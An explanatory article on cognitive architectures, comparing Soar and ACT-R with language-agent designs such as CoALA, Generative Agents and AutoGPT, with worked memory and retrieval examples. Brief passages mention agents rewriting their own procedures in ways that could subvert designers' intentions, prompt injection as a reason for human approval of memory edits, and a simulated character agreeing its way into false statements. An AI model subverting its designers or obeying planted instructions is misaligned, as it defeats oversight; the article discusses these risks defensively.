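# Cognitive architectures built on language models: CoALA, Generative Agents and AutoGPT

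## Soar and ACT-R: how the older cognitive architectures work

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes designed to produce intelligent behaviour across many tasks, given the knowledge each one requires. Soar and ACT-R are the oldest and most widely used examples. Since 2023, programmers have been wrapping large language models in similar memory stores and control loops, which raises the question of how far the newer agents vindicate the older designs or replace them.

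### Production systems

Both architectures run on productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this". A production system is a set of such rules together with a procedure that decides which of them take effect. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who used the idea to describe human problem solving, illustrated it with a thermostat in a 1972 book. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, the paper that introduced the CoALA framework, reproduce the rules, which amount to this (in degrees Fahrenheit):

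- Between 70° and 72°: stop.
- Below 32°: call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
- Below 70° with the furnace off: turn the furnace on.
- Above 72° with the furnace on: turn the furnace off.

The behaviour comes from repeatedly checking the conditions against the current temperature, not from a written sequence of steps. At 20° with the furnace off, however, two conditions hold at once, and the rules alone don't settle which action comes first. A fixed order of priority would be enough for a thermostat. But in a system with thousands of rules, many will match at any moment and the right choice will depend on the goal, so the system needs a much more elaborate procedure for choosing.

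### One task through Soar

Soar dates from the early 1980s, and John Laird, one of its creators, still leads its development. Soar chooses between operators, which are candidate actions that may be internal, such as retrieving a memory, or external, such as moving a robot's arm. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that Soar does not choose between the rules themselves. Some rules propose operators, others evaluate them, and others carry out the selected operator.

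In a toy task from the Soar manual, three blocks, A, B and C, stand on a table, and the goal is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. Working memory, which holds the information available for the agent's current decision, describes the scene in small symbolic statements, such as "this object is a block", "its name is A" and "it is on top of the table".

Soar then runs its decision cycle, the repeated sequence in which an agent takes in its situation, chooses an action and carries it out. It first takes in any new sensory input. Then all rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. One rule marks a block as clear if nothing sits on it. Another proposes an operator for each possible move. There are six here, because each of the three blocks could go onto either of the other two. Evaluation rules can add preferences that mark an operator as better than another, as the best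 available or as ruled out. When no more rules fire or withdraw their contributions, a fixed decision procedure filters the proposed operators by their preferences and selects one.

Suppose Soar selects the move of B onto C. Application rules then change working memory so that B is on C and no longer on the table. C stops counting as clear because the rule that marked it clear no longer matches. In a robot, the application rules would instead write a motor command, which Soar would send out at the end of the cycle. In the manual's program, all six opening moves have a preference meaning "as good as any other", so Soar picks one at random. A separate rule halts the program when the tower is complete.

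### Impasses and chunking

Without the preference that makes the moves interchangeable, the decision procedure has no basis for choosing among the six candidates. Soar then reaches an impasse, a failure to choose or apply an operator. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator that no rule can carry out.

Soar responds by opening a substate, a new workspace linked to the original one, where it works on resolving the impasse. The same decision cycle runs there. Soar has no separate planning module, and Laird describes planning as one of the things that can happen in a substate. If the agent has rules that predict the effects of moves, it can simulate each candidate. If it puts A onto B first, it will have to take A off again before it can put B onto C. Starting with B onto C leaves only one more move. A rule in the substate can therefore create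 a preference marking "B onto C" as the best operator in the original state. This preference is the result of the subproblem, and it lets the decision procedure choose. Soar then discards everything else in the substate.

Soar also learns, through a process its designers call chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate and collects the facts about the original situation on which the result depended. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, the result becomes its action, and variables replace the particular blocks. If working memory describes the goal, the new rule would read roughly as follows: if the goal is a tower of three blocks, the bottom block is on the table, all three are clear, and an operator would move the middle block onto the bottom one, then prefer that operator. The next time this situation arises, the rule fires along with all the others,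 so no tie occurs and the agent doesn't repeat the search.

Chunking requires the reasoning in the substate to be deterministic, so Soar does not use it where numerical estimates of reward drove the choice. Soar also learns no new rule if the problem disappears before the agent solves it, as in the Soar manual's example of a child who throws block A out of a window while the agent is still deliberating. Finally, chunking only compiles knowledge that the agent already had in a slower form. It spares the agent a second search, but the rules that made the first search possible, such as the predictions of what each move does, must come from elsewhere.

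### Three long-term memories

Procedural memory, the long-term store of how to act, holds all these rules. Soar also has semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for the agent's own past experiences. It doesn't keep every known fact in working memory because matching rules against working memory becomes much slower as it grows. Instead, a rule places a cue, such as a room with a trash can in it, in a buffer, and the memory returns the item that fits best.

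Soar automatically stores a snapshot of its main workspace at the end of every decision, and an agent can replay these episodes forwards or backwards from any point. Facts are different, because an agent has to store them in semantic memory deliberately. Laird gives the example of recalling when you last saw your mother's sister. A Soar agent would look up who the sister is in semantic memory, then search episodic memory for the most recent meeting.

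### ACT-R: buffers, utility and activation

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University built ACT-R, short for "adaptive control of thought–rational", from similar parts but with much tighter restrictions. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a set of modules for vision, hand movement, goals and memory. Each module communicates through a buffer that holds one item. The central production system can read only the buffers, and one production fires in each cycle, which lasts about 50 milliseconds according to the theory.

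When several production rules match, ACT-R chooses by utility, a learned number attached to each rule. The 2004 version computed utility as *PG* − *C*, where *P* is the estimated probability that the rule leads to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected time to reach it. In the current version, each reward adjusts the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). ACT-R adds random noise to the utilities, so it usually picks the rule with the highest utility but sometimes tries another.

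Much of what an ACT-R model does is retrieve memories and use them. *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, by Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, describes a model of a task in which participants run a simulated sugar factory. They set the size of the workforce each day and try to hold output at 9 tons. Output depends on the workforce and on the previous day's output. People get better at the task with practice but cannot explain this relation afterwards. The model needs two main rules. The first searches memory for a past day with the same previous output and the desired new output, and the second copies that day's workforce. If yesterday's output was 7 tons, the model might retrieve a near match, such as a day when eight workers took the factory from 6 tons to 9, and set the workforce to eight again. Participants hit the target on 8 of the first 40 trials and 15 of the next 40, while the model hit it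 on 9 and 14.

Which memory comes back depends partly on how well it fits the request and partly on its activation, a number that sets how likely and how fast a stored fact is to be retrieved. Activation is the sum of a contextual part, which rises when the fact has strong links to the current goal, and a base level, which reflects the history of its use:

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

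Here *n* is the number of past uses, *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time in seconds since the *j*-th use, and *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5. If the system used a fact 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the recent use contributes 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.316, and the older one contributes 100<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.1. The sum is about 0.416, and its natural logarithm, the base level, is about −0.88. The minus sign has no meaning by itself, because the base level matters only in comparison with competing facts and a retrieval threshold. If another 90 seconds pass without a use, the base level falls to about −1.76.

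Retrieval time is *F*e<sup>−*A*</sup>, where *A* is the total activation and *F* is a constant that the modeller fits to the task. Ignoring context, the fact in the example takes 2.4 times *F* to retrieve at first and 5.8 times *F* after the extra 90 seconds. Because activation is noisy, retrieval succeeds in about half of attempts when a fact is exactly at the threshold.

The equation has a rationale beyond fitting data. Anderson and Lael Schooler had studied how an item's past occurrences predict whether it will turn up again, and found that this formula tracks the logarithm of the odds. It also predicts laboratory results well. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues discuss, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. They were slower when the person or the place appeared in three sentences instead of one, and faster with practice. ACT-R's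 predicted times correlated with the observed ones at 0.986, after the modellers had estimated two constants. This close fit is much stronger evidence for ACT-R's account of recognising practised sentences than for the architecture as a whole.

### Two aims

The restrictions reflect what each system was for. ACT-R's main purpose is to explain human behaviour, down to reaction times and errors, while Soar's is to support capable agents, though researchers have used each for the other purpose too. ACT-R's one-item buffers are inconvenient for building agents, but they serve as a hypothesis about how the mind works. Laird notes that Soar places no limit on the size of working memory, which helps in building complex agents but makes the system less likely to reproduce human limits on short-term memory.

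Learning differs in the same way. ACT-R merges two productions that fire in succession into one new rule, but it has to form that rule repeatedly before the rule displaces the original pair. Soar can use a learned rule, which it calls a "chunk", as soon as it has learned it. In ACT-R, a "chunk" is an item in memory. To make Soar match how people acquire skills, Laird's group had to modify it so that it also needed repetition. ACT-R also keeps facts and experiences in one store, while Soar has a separate store for each.

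ACT-R has mostly been used in psychology, to model list learning, categorisation and sentence processing. Its memory equation has also been used outside psychology. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) applies it to personalisation, with a separate activation for each user. Soar has been used to build working agents. TacAir-Soar, which was built in the 1990s and now has more than 8,000 rules, flew simulated aircraft on the full range of US tactical air missions for military training. Rosie, begun in 2011, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including their legal moves and winning conditions, from instructions in restricted English.

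### Why interest declined

Despite such systems, cognitive architectures became less popular within AI over several decades. Sumers and colleagues give two reasons. The systems needed many rules written in advance, and they worked only in domains that a programmer could describe in logical predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "B is on C". A programmer can describe a table with three blocks this way, but not a customer's complaint or an unfamiliar kitchen, because nobody can list beforehand which predicates will matter.

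Soar had mechanisms for turning knowledge into fast, organised action, but far too little knowledge for them to use. Laird's own assessment of Soar supports Sumers and colleagues, who argue for language models as the remedy. Laird grades Soar on 15 capabilities of a general agent, giving it a "yes" on eight, a "partial" on five and a "no" on two, one of which is common-sense knowledge. Language gets a "partial" because even Rosie cannot handle unrestricted English. The ability Laird misses most is growing into a capable agent from just the architecture and some innate knowledge. Rosie does not get far without a person closely guiding it.

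### Language models and the simplest language agent

A large language model, by contrast, gets broad knowledge from training on an enormous body of text, without anyone writing that knowledge down as rules. It takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. Sumers and colleagues treat the model itself as a kind of production system. The model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account in one call. It retains nothing between calls, so another program has to put the history of the first nine calls back into the input if the tenth is to reflect them.

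That program is the harness, which builds the model's input, runs its tools and keeps its memory. A language agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and receives their results. The simplest well-known design is ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Shunyu Yao, also an author of the CoALA paper, published it with colleagues in 2022. If asked where a novel's author was born, the model might write that it first needs the author's name, then request a search for the title. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far, and calls the model again. With the name in its input, the model writes that it now needs a birthplace and requests a second search. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of an action.

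ReAct's loop is much simpler than Soar's decision cycle. The accumulated text serves as working memory, and ReAct adds no long-term store beyond what the model learned in training. The model proposes one action and the harness carries it out, with no stage for comparing rival candidates. The loop also has nothing like an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews far more elaborate agents and lists Soar's full sequence, from impasse to substate to compiled rule, among the combinations they still lack.

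## CoALA: a framework that treats the language model as a production system

Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University released the CoALA paper in 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They proposed a framework for describing language agents and used it to survey existing ones, but did not build a new agent or run an experiment. At the time, research groups used their own terms for what their agents did, such as "tool use", "grounding" and "actions", which made the agents hard to compare. Sumers and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary from cognitive architectures, justifying it with an analogy between language models and production systems.

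### Rewriting strings

The rules of Soar and of the thermostat test facts about a situation. Production systems began, however, as a way of rewriting strings of symbols, in work that the logician Emil Post published in 1943. A rule of the form

$$XYZ \rightarrow XWZ$$

allows the system to replace the string *XYZ* with *XWZ* wherever it occurs. A language model also turns one string into another. If *X* is the prompt and *Y* is a continuation, a call to the model has the form *X* → *X Y*. Many continuations are possible, so the model assigns each one a probability, *P*(*Y* | *X*), and the call draws one of them. In this sense, Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a probabilistic production system.

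Rules alone determine only which strings can arise. To compute something, the system also needs control flow, which settles the order in which the rules apply. The paper's example divides a number by five. It writes the number as a row of strokes and uses three rules, with the highest priority at the top:

- Subtract: `*|||||` becomes `|*`.
- Halt: `*` stays as it is, and the system stops.
- Start: the empty string becomes `*`.

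At each step the system applies the highest rule that matches, at the leftmost place where it matches. The number 11 goes through these stages:

```
|||||||||||
*|||||||||||
|*||||||
||*|
```

At first there is no star, so only the "start" rule applies, and it puts a star at the front. The "subtract" rule then applies twice, each time removing five strokes from the right of the star and adding one on the left. That leaves one stroke on the right, which is too few to subtract five from, so the "halt" rule applies. The answer is 2 (the strokes on the left) remainder 1 (the stroke on the right). If "halt" were listed above "subtract", the system would stop as soon as the star appeared and give 0 remainder 11.

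### Prompting as control flow

When a prompt contains nothing but a question, the only control flow is in the model's weights, which make some continuations likelier than others. Prompting methods add steps around the call. If Q is a question, A an answer, O a retrieved text and C a criticism, some common methods look like this:

- Plain question: Q → Q A
- Retrieval: Q → Q O → Q O A
- Self-critique: Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A

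In self-critique, the harness sends the model a question and receives an answer. It sends both back and asks the model to find faults, then asks for a new answer that takes the criticism into account. Each step in a sequence like this is a production. Some steps run ordinary code, such as fetching a page from Wikipedia, and others call the model. In self-critique the programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, whereas in ReAct the model's output determines the next step.

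Like a set of production rules, a language model can carry out a task of many steps only if some procedure decides when to apply it and to what. The analogy also helps to explain why techniques as different as retrieval and self-critique combine easily, since each only adds text for the next step to use.

But language models lack several useful properties of productions. Anyone can read the "subtract" rule and see when it will fire. Sumers and colleagues concede that a model's billions of parameters can't be read this way, and that random sampling makes its behaviour even harder to analyse and control. More important for the comparison with Soar, a production does nothing when its condition fails, while a language model returns some continuation for any prompt, including prompts about which it has no useful knowledge. The model itself therefore has no equivalent of the situation in which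 no rule has anything to propose, which Soar treats as an impasse. Chunking also needs deterministic reasoning and a record of the facts that each rule tested, and a sampled continuation provides neither.

The formal part of the analogy also proves little, because almost any program that adds text to text fits the pattern *X* → *X Y*. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, including Griffiths, define a language model as a function from a string to a probability distribution over strings and don't use productions at all. The CoALA paper suggests only that the controls people devised for production systems *might* suit language models equally well. Experiments with agents are needed to settle whether they do.

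### Memories and actions

Working memory in CoALA is a data structure that the harness keeps between calls to the model, separate from the context window. For each call, the harness inserts only some of its contents, such as the current goal and the latest observation, into a prompt template. It then parses the model's reply into new variables, such as an action's name and arguments, and stores those in working memory too.

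CoALA's long-term memories have the same names as Soar's, and its episodic and semantic memories hold the same kinds of content. Its procedural memory consists of the know-how implicit in the model's weights and the explicit code of the harness. An agent can start with no episodes or facts, but its designer has to supply the code it needs to run. Code is easy to read, unlike the weights, but it is more likely to fail in situations its author did not foresee. Sumers and colleagues advise using code sparingly, for general algorithms such as tree search that make up for a weakness of the model.

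CoALA divides actions into external and internal ones. External actions, which the paper calls grounding, act on physical surroundings, on people or other agents, or on digital systems such as websites, and they bring observations back as text. Internal actions differ in which memory they read or write:

- Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory.
- Reasoning uses the model to process the contents of working memory and writes the result back there.
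- Learning writes to long-term memory.

Sumers and colleagues describe reasoning as something language models add to cognitive architectures, replacing the hand-written rules of older ones. They define learning very broadly, to include saving a record of events, retraining the model's weights and adding new code. For example, Reflexion, an agent that reviews its failed attempts, learns when it stores the conclusion that a kitchen has no dishwasher.

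### The decision cycle and a retail assistant

Each decision cycle begins with planning, in which the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, assign them values and select one. The values can come from a fixed rule, the probabilities the model assigns, a separately trained estimator or the model's written judgement. The agent may take the action with the highest value, sample among the candidates or hold a majority vote. It may also reject them all and propose again. Once it has selected a grounding or learning action, it executes that action and the cycle starts again.

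Sumers and colleagues illustrate how a designer would use these categories by sketching an assistant for an online shop. Its semantic memory contains the items for sale, its episodic memory each customer's purchases and conversations, and its procedural memory the functions that query both. Working memory keeps track of the current dialogue. The assistant can read all the long-term stores but write only to episodic memory, since it should not change the inventory or its own code.

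Suppose a customer who has twice bought running shoes asks for "something for the rain". The assistant retrieves the earlier purchases, which make a running jacket a better guess than an umbrella, and searches the inventory. In an explicit step, the model then evaluates whether the results would satisfy the request. If so, the assistant shows them. Otherwise, it can search again. It learns only after the conversation, by summarising the exchange and storing the summary in episodic memory.

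The paper also proposes two criteria, controllability and coupling, for deciding where such an agent ends and its environment begins. The live Wikipedia is external because other people can change it without warning, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as memory. Similarly, running code on the agent's own virtual machine counts as reasoning, and running it on an outside machine counts as grounding. Coupling helps distinguish one agent from several. A proposing prompt and an evaluating prompt designed to depend on each other are parts of one agent, but if each would be useful alone, it may be better to call them two agents.

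The shop's inventory should count as external under the first criterion, because the shop can change it at any time and the assistant cannot change it at all. The paper nevertheless classes it as semantic memory. Sumers and colleagues let practitioners choose a framing as long as they apply it consistently, so the criteria are better understood as conventions for describing agents than as findings about where an agent ends.

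### Five agents in CoALA's terms

The survey applies the framework in detail to ReAct and four other agents: SayCan, which directs a kitchen robot; Voyager, which plays Minecraft; Generative Agents, simulated characters in a game world; and Tree of Thoughts, which solves puzzles by searching through partial solutions. Every agent has some procedural memory in its code and weights, so the table lists procedural memory only for agents that can add to it.

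| Agent | Long-term memory | External actions | Internal actions | Decision stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | none | physical | none | evaluate |
| ReAct | none | digital | reasoning | propose |
| Voyager | procedural | digital | reasoning, retrieval, learning | propose |
| Generative Agents | episodic, semantic | digital, other agents | reasoning, retrieval, learning | propose |
| Tree of Thoughts | none | submitting an answer | reasoning | propose, evaluate, select |

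SayCan needs no proposal stage because it has a fixed list of 551 skills, such as "find the apple", and scores all of them. The score combines the language model's estimate of how useful a skill would be with a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry it out in its current situation.

Of the five agents, only Tree of Thoughts goes through all three stages of planning, and it can return to an earlier partial solution when a line of thought fails. But it keeps no memory from one puzzle to the next. Voyager and Generative Agents learn, but they propose a single action without comparing it with others. Soar combines long-term learning with a full comparison of candidates, which none of the five does. Sumers and colleagues considered more deliberate decision-making one of the most exciting directions for future agents.

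### What CoALA leaves out of Soar

Sumers and colleagues make a mistake in summarizing Soar that affects the comparison. They write that Soar evaluates productions and applies the one that matches best. Laird makes clear that Soar chooses between operators, not rules, and uses the best match only to retrieve an item from semantic or episodic memory. In comparing the two architectures, he explains that ACT-R is the one that chooses a single rule by its degree of match and its utility. The CoALA paper's next few sentences, which describe separate steps for proposing, ranking and implementing actions, are more accurate.

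If Soar simply applied the best match, it would rarely get stuck, and impasses would seem unimportant. Sumers and colleagues discuss impasses in a footnote that mentions ties and the absence of a valid action but omits the case in which the agent has selected an operator and cannot carry it out. CoALA's closest equivalent to impasse handling is the option to reject every candidate and propose again. The framework does not require a separate workspace for resolving the impasse or a step that turns the solution into a rule. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) similarly observes that CoALA prescribes no formal chunking mechanism and relies on prompts and completions where ACT-R has explicit activation formulas.

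CoALA also treats learning as an action that the agent can select in place of an external one, although the paper acknowledges that most existing agents learn on a fixed schedule. In Soar, by contrast, the only kind of learning the agent can choose is storing facts.

Another criticism concerns the memory types that CoALA did adopt. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a research finding about a training method with an agent's memory of being corrected by a user about that method yesterday. The finding should stand until better evidence replaces it, while the memory should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. CoALA puts them in stores with different names but does not give those stores different rules for updating or forgetting. This is a fair complaint about a framework meant to guide design, and Sumers and colleagues themselves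 note that research on language agents had neglected modifying and deleting memories.

Fan and Lan rate separately whether a newer system documents its descent from an older architecture and how deeply it implements the older mechanism. CoALA is their example of documented descent, but a system can cite an older architecture and resemble it only in its interface.

Liu and colleagues say that CoALA left how to build such agents to future work. They propose borrowing a specific sequence of steps from a cognitive model or an algorithm. One example, an agent that advises people on what to say, draws on a theory of communication in which speakers anticipate how listeners will interpret them. The agent drafts several messages, builds profiles of the likely audiences, simulates their reactions and recommends the message that does best. A designer could describe this sequence in CoALA's terms, but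 CoALA does not specify it.

### Agents that edit their own procedures

Soar can learn new rules, but Laird describes its modules and the connections between them as fixed. CoALA allows an agent, in principle, to rewrite its prompts, skills, retrieval methods and even its procedures for learning and making decisions. Sumers and colleagues warn that writing to procedural memory is significantly riskier than writing to the other memory stores, because an agent can easily introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. They knew of no language agent that changed its own procedures for learning or making decisions. They also suggest that designers may do best to give an agent only the actions its task requires.

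Software companies have adopted CoALA's memory types. LangChain, which makes tools for building language agents, cites the paper in its documentation. The documentation's examples are facts about a user for semantic memory, the agent's past actions for episodic memory, and the agent's system prompt, or standing instructions, for procedural memory.

Chase (2026), in *How we built Agent Builder’s memory system*, describes a LangChain product that stores these memories as files. If a user asks for bullet points instead of paragraphs in a meeting summary, the agent adds the preference to its own instruction file and follows it the next time. This is a small example of an agent rewriting its procedural memory. By default, a person has to approve every edit, mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Users can turn approval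 off.

The product launched without episodic memory, which Chase considered less important for agents that repeat one task. Chase also classes "skills", or instructions for particular tasks, as semantic memory, although CoALA's definitions would make them procedural. The agents were good at adding details to their files but poor at generalising from them. For example, Chase's email assistant began listing individual vendors whose unsolicited messages it should ignore, when one rule covering all such messages would have been enough. Soar's chunking, by contrast, generalises a rule while forming it, as far as the reasoning behind the rule allows.

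### The GPT-N objection

Sumers and colleagues also ask whether better models will make their framework unnecessary. Agent design had already changed with each generation of models. Researchers had to combine GPT-2 with reinforcement learning to generate actions, while GPT-4 could begin to evaluate and refine its own output. Sumers and colleagues therefore imagine a future "GPT-N" that lists all possible actions, simulates and evaluates each one, and keeps all its long-term memory in a very long context window. Its successor, GPT-N+1, might do the same work implicitly in its neurons and produce the next action without written reasoning.

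They replied that these extremes seemed unlikely in the immediate future, and that gradual improvements would change how much each part of CoALA mattered. A longer context window could reduce the need for long-term memory, and better internal simulation could allow longer plans. CoALA could still help to organise the tasks on which agents succeed or fail and suggest where code would help. They argued that even with GPT-N+1, it could guide researchers looking for the circuits that carry out each function.

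Some of the work has since moved into the model. Soon after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, Yao said in Latent Space's podcast *Language Agents* that combining reasoning with tool calls was already the default. Yao's 2025 essay *The Second Half* goes further, describing a working recipe that uses language and reasoning to solve a wide range of reinforcement learning tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models can often break a task into parts and solve them without a separate module for each step. They still favour modular designs, arguing that people can interpret them more easily and that no single design suits every problem.

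The suggestion about circuits is the least convincing part of the original reply, because it assumes that a model that had learned to act well would divide the work roughly as CoALA does. The retail assistant is a better argument for keeping some structure outside the model. If GPT-N retained nothing between calls, a harness would still have to store its memories and supply them again. And however good the model's judgement, the shop could be sure that the assistant would not alter the inventory only if a program outside the model denied it write access.

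## Generative Agents and AutoGPT: memory and control loops in two agents of 2023

A harness that stores an agent's memories also has to select which of them to show the model on each call. Two programs released in the spring of 2023 handled this differently. Generative Agents was a research project that simulated the inhabitants of a small town, and AutoGPT was a free program meant to carry out any task a user typed in. Both ran on models that are long outdated, so neither shows what language agents can do in 2026. But their designs are simple enough to compare part by part with Soar and ACT-R.

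### Twenty-five villagers and their memories

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game *The Sims*, with 25 characters. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, produced everything the characters did and said. Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy and has a wife who teaches at a college and a son who studies music. The harness split this paragraph into phrases and stored each one as a memory. It then added a sentence for everything the character perceived, such as "the refrigerator is empty", and recorded when that sentence was created and last retrieved.

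Park and colleagues call this record the memory stream. It soon outgrew GPT-3.5's context window, and they expected that a full record would distract the model anyway. Before each call, the harness therefore scored every memory against the current situation and inserted the highest-scoring ones that fitted:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

- Recency is 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>, where *h* is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. It is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week.
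- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the model gives when the harness stores the memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to a description of the current situation. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the harness computes the cosine similarity of the two lists.

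The harness rescales each of the three components so that its lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then adds them with equal weight.

Suppose someone asks Klaus Mueller, a student, about his plans for Valentine's Day, and his stream holds only three memories. With invented ratings and similarities, the scores would be:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
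|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria invited him to a party (a day ago) | 0.887 → 0.81 | 8 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.81 |
| He ate breakfast (an hour ago) | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |
| A professor praised his research (a week ago) | 0.431 → 0 | 6 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 0.88 |

The invitation scores highest by a wide margin, and breakfast outscores the professor's praise only because it is more recent. Rescaling also makes each memory's score depend on the other memories in the stream. Without the week-old memory, the invitation would be the older of the remaining two, and its recency would drop from 0.81 to 0.

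### Reflection and planning

Characters that could draw only on observations did badly on questions that required inference. When asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew. Park and colleagues therefore added a process called reflection. It starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The harness shows the model the 100 latest memories and asks for three questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for conclusions, with references to the supporting memories. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The conclusions go into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who is also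 absorbed in research.

Planning keeps a character's behaviour consistent over time. If the model chooses only what to do at the present moment, Klaus eats lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. To prevent this, the model drafts each day in five to eight broad parts, then divides them into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans are also stored in the memory stream. At every time step, the harness prompts the model with the character's new observations to decide whether the character should continue the plan or react. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the model generates a reaction in which John asks about Eddy's music, and the harness then prompts it to rewrite John's plan from that point.

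### What the ablation found

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days, which took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model use. They then interviewed the characters with questions about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their deeper views of other people. The 100 evaluators, whom they recruited online, each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. Four sets came from versions of the agent with different access to the memory stream. For the fifth, a crowdworker watched the replay and answered in the character's voice. TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players, turned the rankings into scores:

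| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Without any of the memory stream | 21.21 |

The differences between conditions were all statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Park and colleagues report an effect size of 8.16 standard deviations between the full architecture and the version without memories. TrueSkill's standard deviations measure uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, rather than how much individual judgements varied. If the ratings use TrueSkill's default settings, as their average of about 25 suggests, the full architecture would beat the version without memories in roughly 93% of comparisons and the version without reflections in roughly 69%. About half of the total gap comes from observations alone.

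The ablation is good evidence that access to memories made the answers more believable. It is weaker evidence about how the characters behaved, because every version used memories accumulated under the full architecture, and the reduced versions lost access to parts of them only for the interview. Park and colleagues expect that this understates the differences, since a character without plans would have spent its days differently. The crowdworkers were a weak baseline, and four of their 25 sets of answers were so poor that other workers had to redo them. None of the conditions varied the retrieval score, so the experiment provides no evidence for the choice of equal weights or the decay factor.

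The characters seldom made up entire events, but they failed to recall some memories and embellished others. Tom knew that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's party, yet wasn't sure there was a party, because the harness had retrieved one memory and not the other. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. News of the party spread from Isabella to 12 other characters during the two days, but only five of them came, and four of the absentees had no conflicting plans and said they were interested. Some characters walked into shops after closing time or into an occupied one-person bathroom. Isabella accepted so many suggestions from others that she eventually said she loved English literature. Better retrieval would have helped Tom but not Yuriko or Isabella, because Yuriko's error came from GPT-3.5's general knowledge and Isabella's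 probably came from the model's training to be agreeable.

### Comparison with ACT-R and with episodic memory

Like ACT-R's activation, the retrieval score combines a memory's history with its fit to the present context. But ACT-R's base level counts every past use of a memory, while Smallville's recency counts only the last one. If a character recalled one memory ten times and another once, all about an hour ago, both would have the same recency. In ACT-R, the memory recalled ten times would have a base level about 2.3 higher and, other things being equal, a tenth of the predicted retrieval time.

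Forgetting also follows a different curve. In ACT-R, the contribution of a single use of a memory falls by about 80% between the first hour and the end of the first day, then more slowly. Smallville's raw recency score falls by only 11% over the same period and loses most of its value later. Smallville also has no retrieval threshold like ACT-R's, so it always fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories available. ACT-R's curve is based on Anderson and Schooler's findings, while Park and colleagues present theirs as one workable choice among many.

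Other researchers often cite Generative Agents as an example of episodic memory, though its developers don't use the term. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, checked it against nine properties of episodic memory, based on earlier work in Laird's group:

| Property | Meaning | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The agent stores memories without deciding to | Partly |
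| Autobiographical | Memories concern the agent's own life | Yes |
| Autonoetic | The agent can tell remembering from present understanding | Unclear |
| Segmented | Episodes begin and end where events do | No |
| Variable in length | A memory can cover a short or a long stretch | Yes |
| Cue-based | Something in the situation prompts retrieval | Partly |
| Spontaneous | Retrieval happens without a decision | Yes |
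| Deliberate | The agent can construct a cue and search with it | No |
| Encoding-specific | Matching the original context brings a memory back | Partly |

Their example of the last property is a person who returns to a former home and remembers living there, because the floor plan matches what the person stored at the time. Smallville's relevance score compares the meanings of sentences, so it would often miss such a match.

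Some of the other entries are doubtful. Wray and colleagues write that reflection follows a fixed number of observations, such as every 100, but Park and colleagues report that it starts when total importance passes 150, and that the model is given 100 memories during reflection. The "no" for segmentation is probably still right, since the total could pass 150 in the middle of a conversation. Wray and colleagues also rate storage as only partly automatic because a periodic process saves a subset of memories, but in Park and colleagues' account the harness saves every observation. The "no" for deliberate retrieval doesn't account for reflection, in which the model writes the questions that the harness searches with, even if it cannot decide when to do so.

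### Memory modules against the full record

Later models can read far more text in one call, so researchers can now test whether a memory module does better than giving the model all the text. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods, though not the one from Generative Agents. It tested nine of them with DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions about long texts and compared the results with those of the same model reading the raw text.

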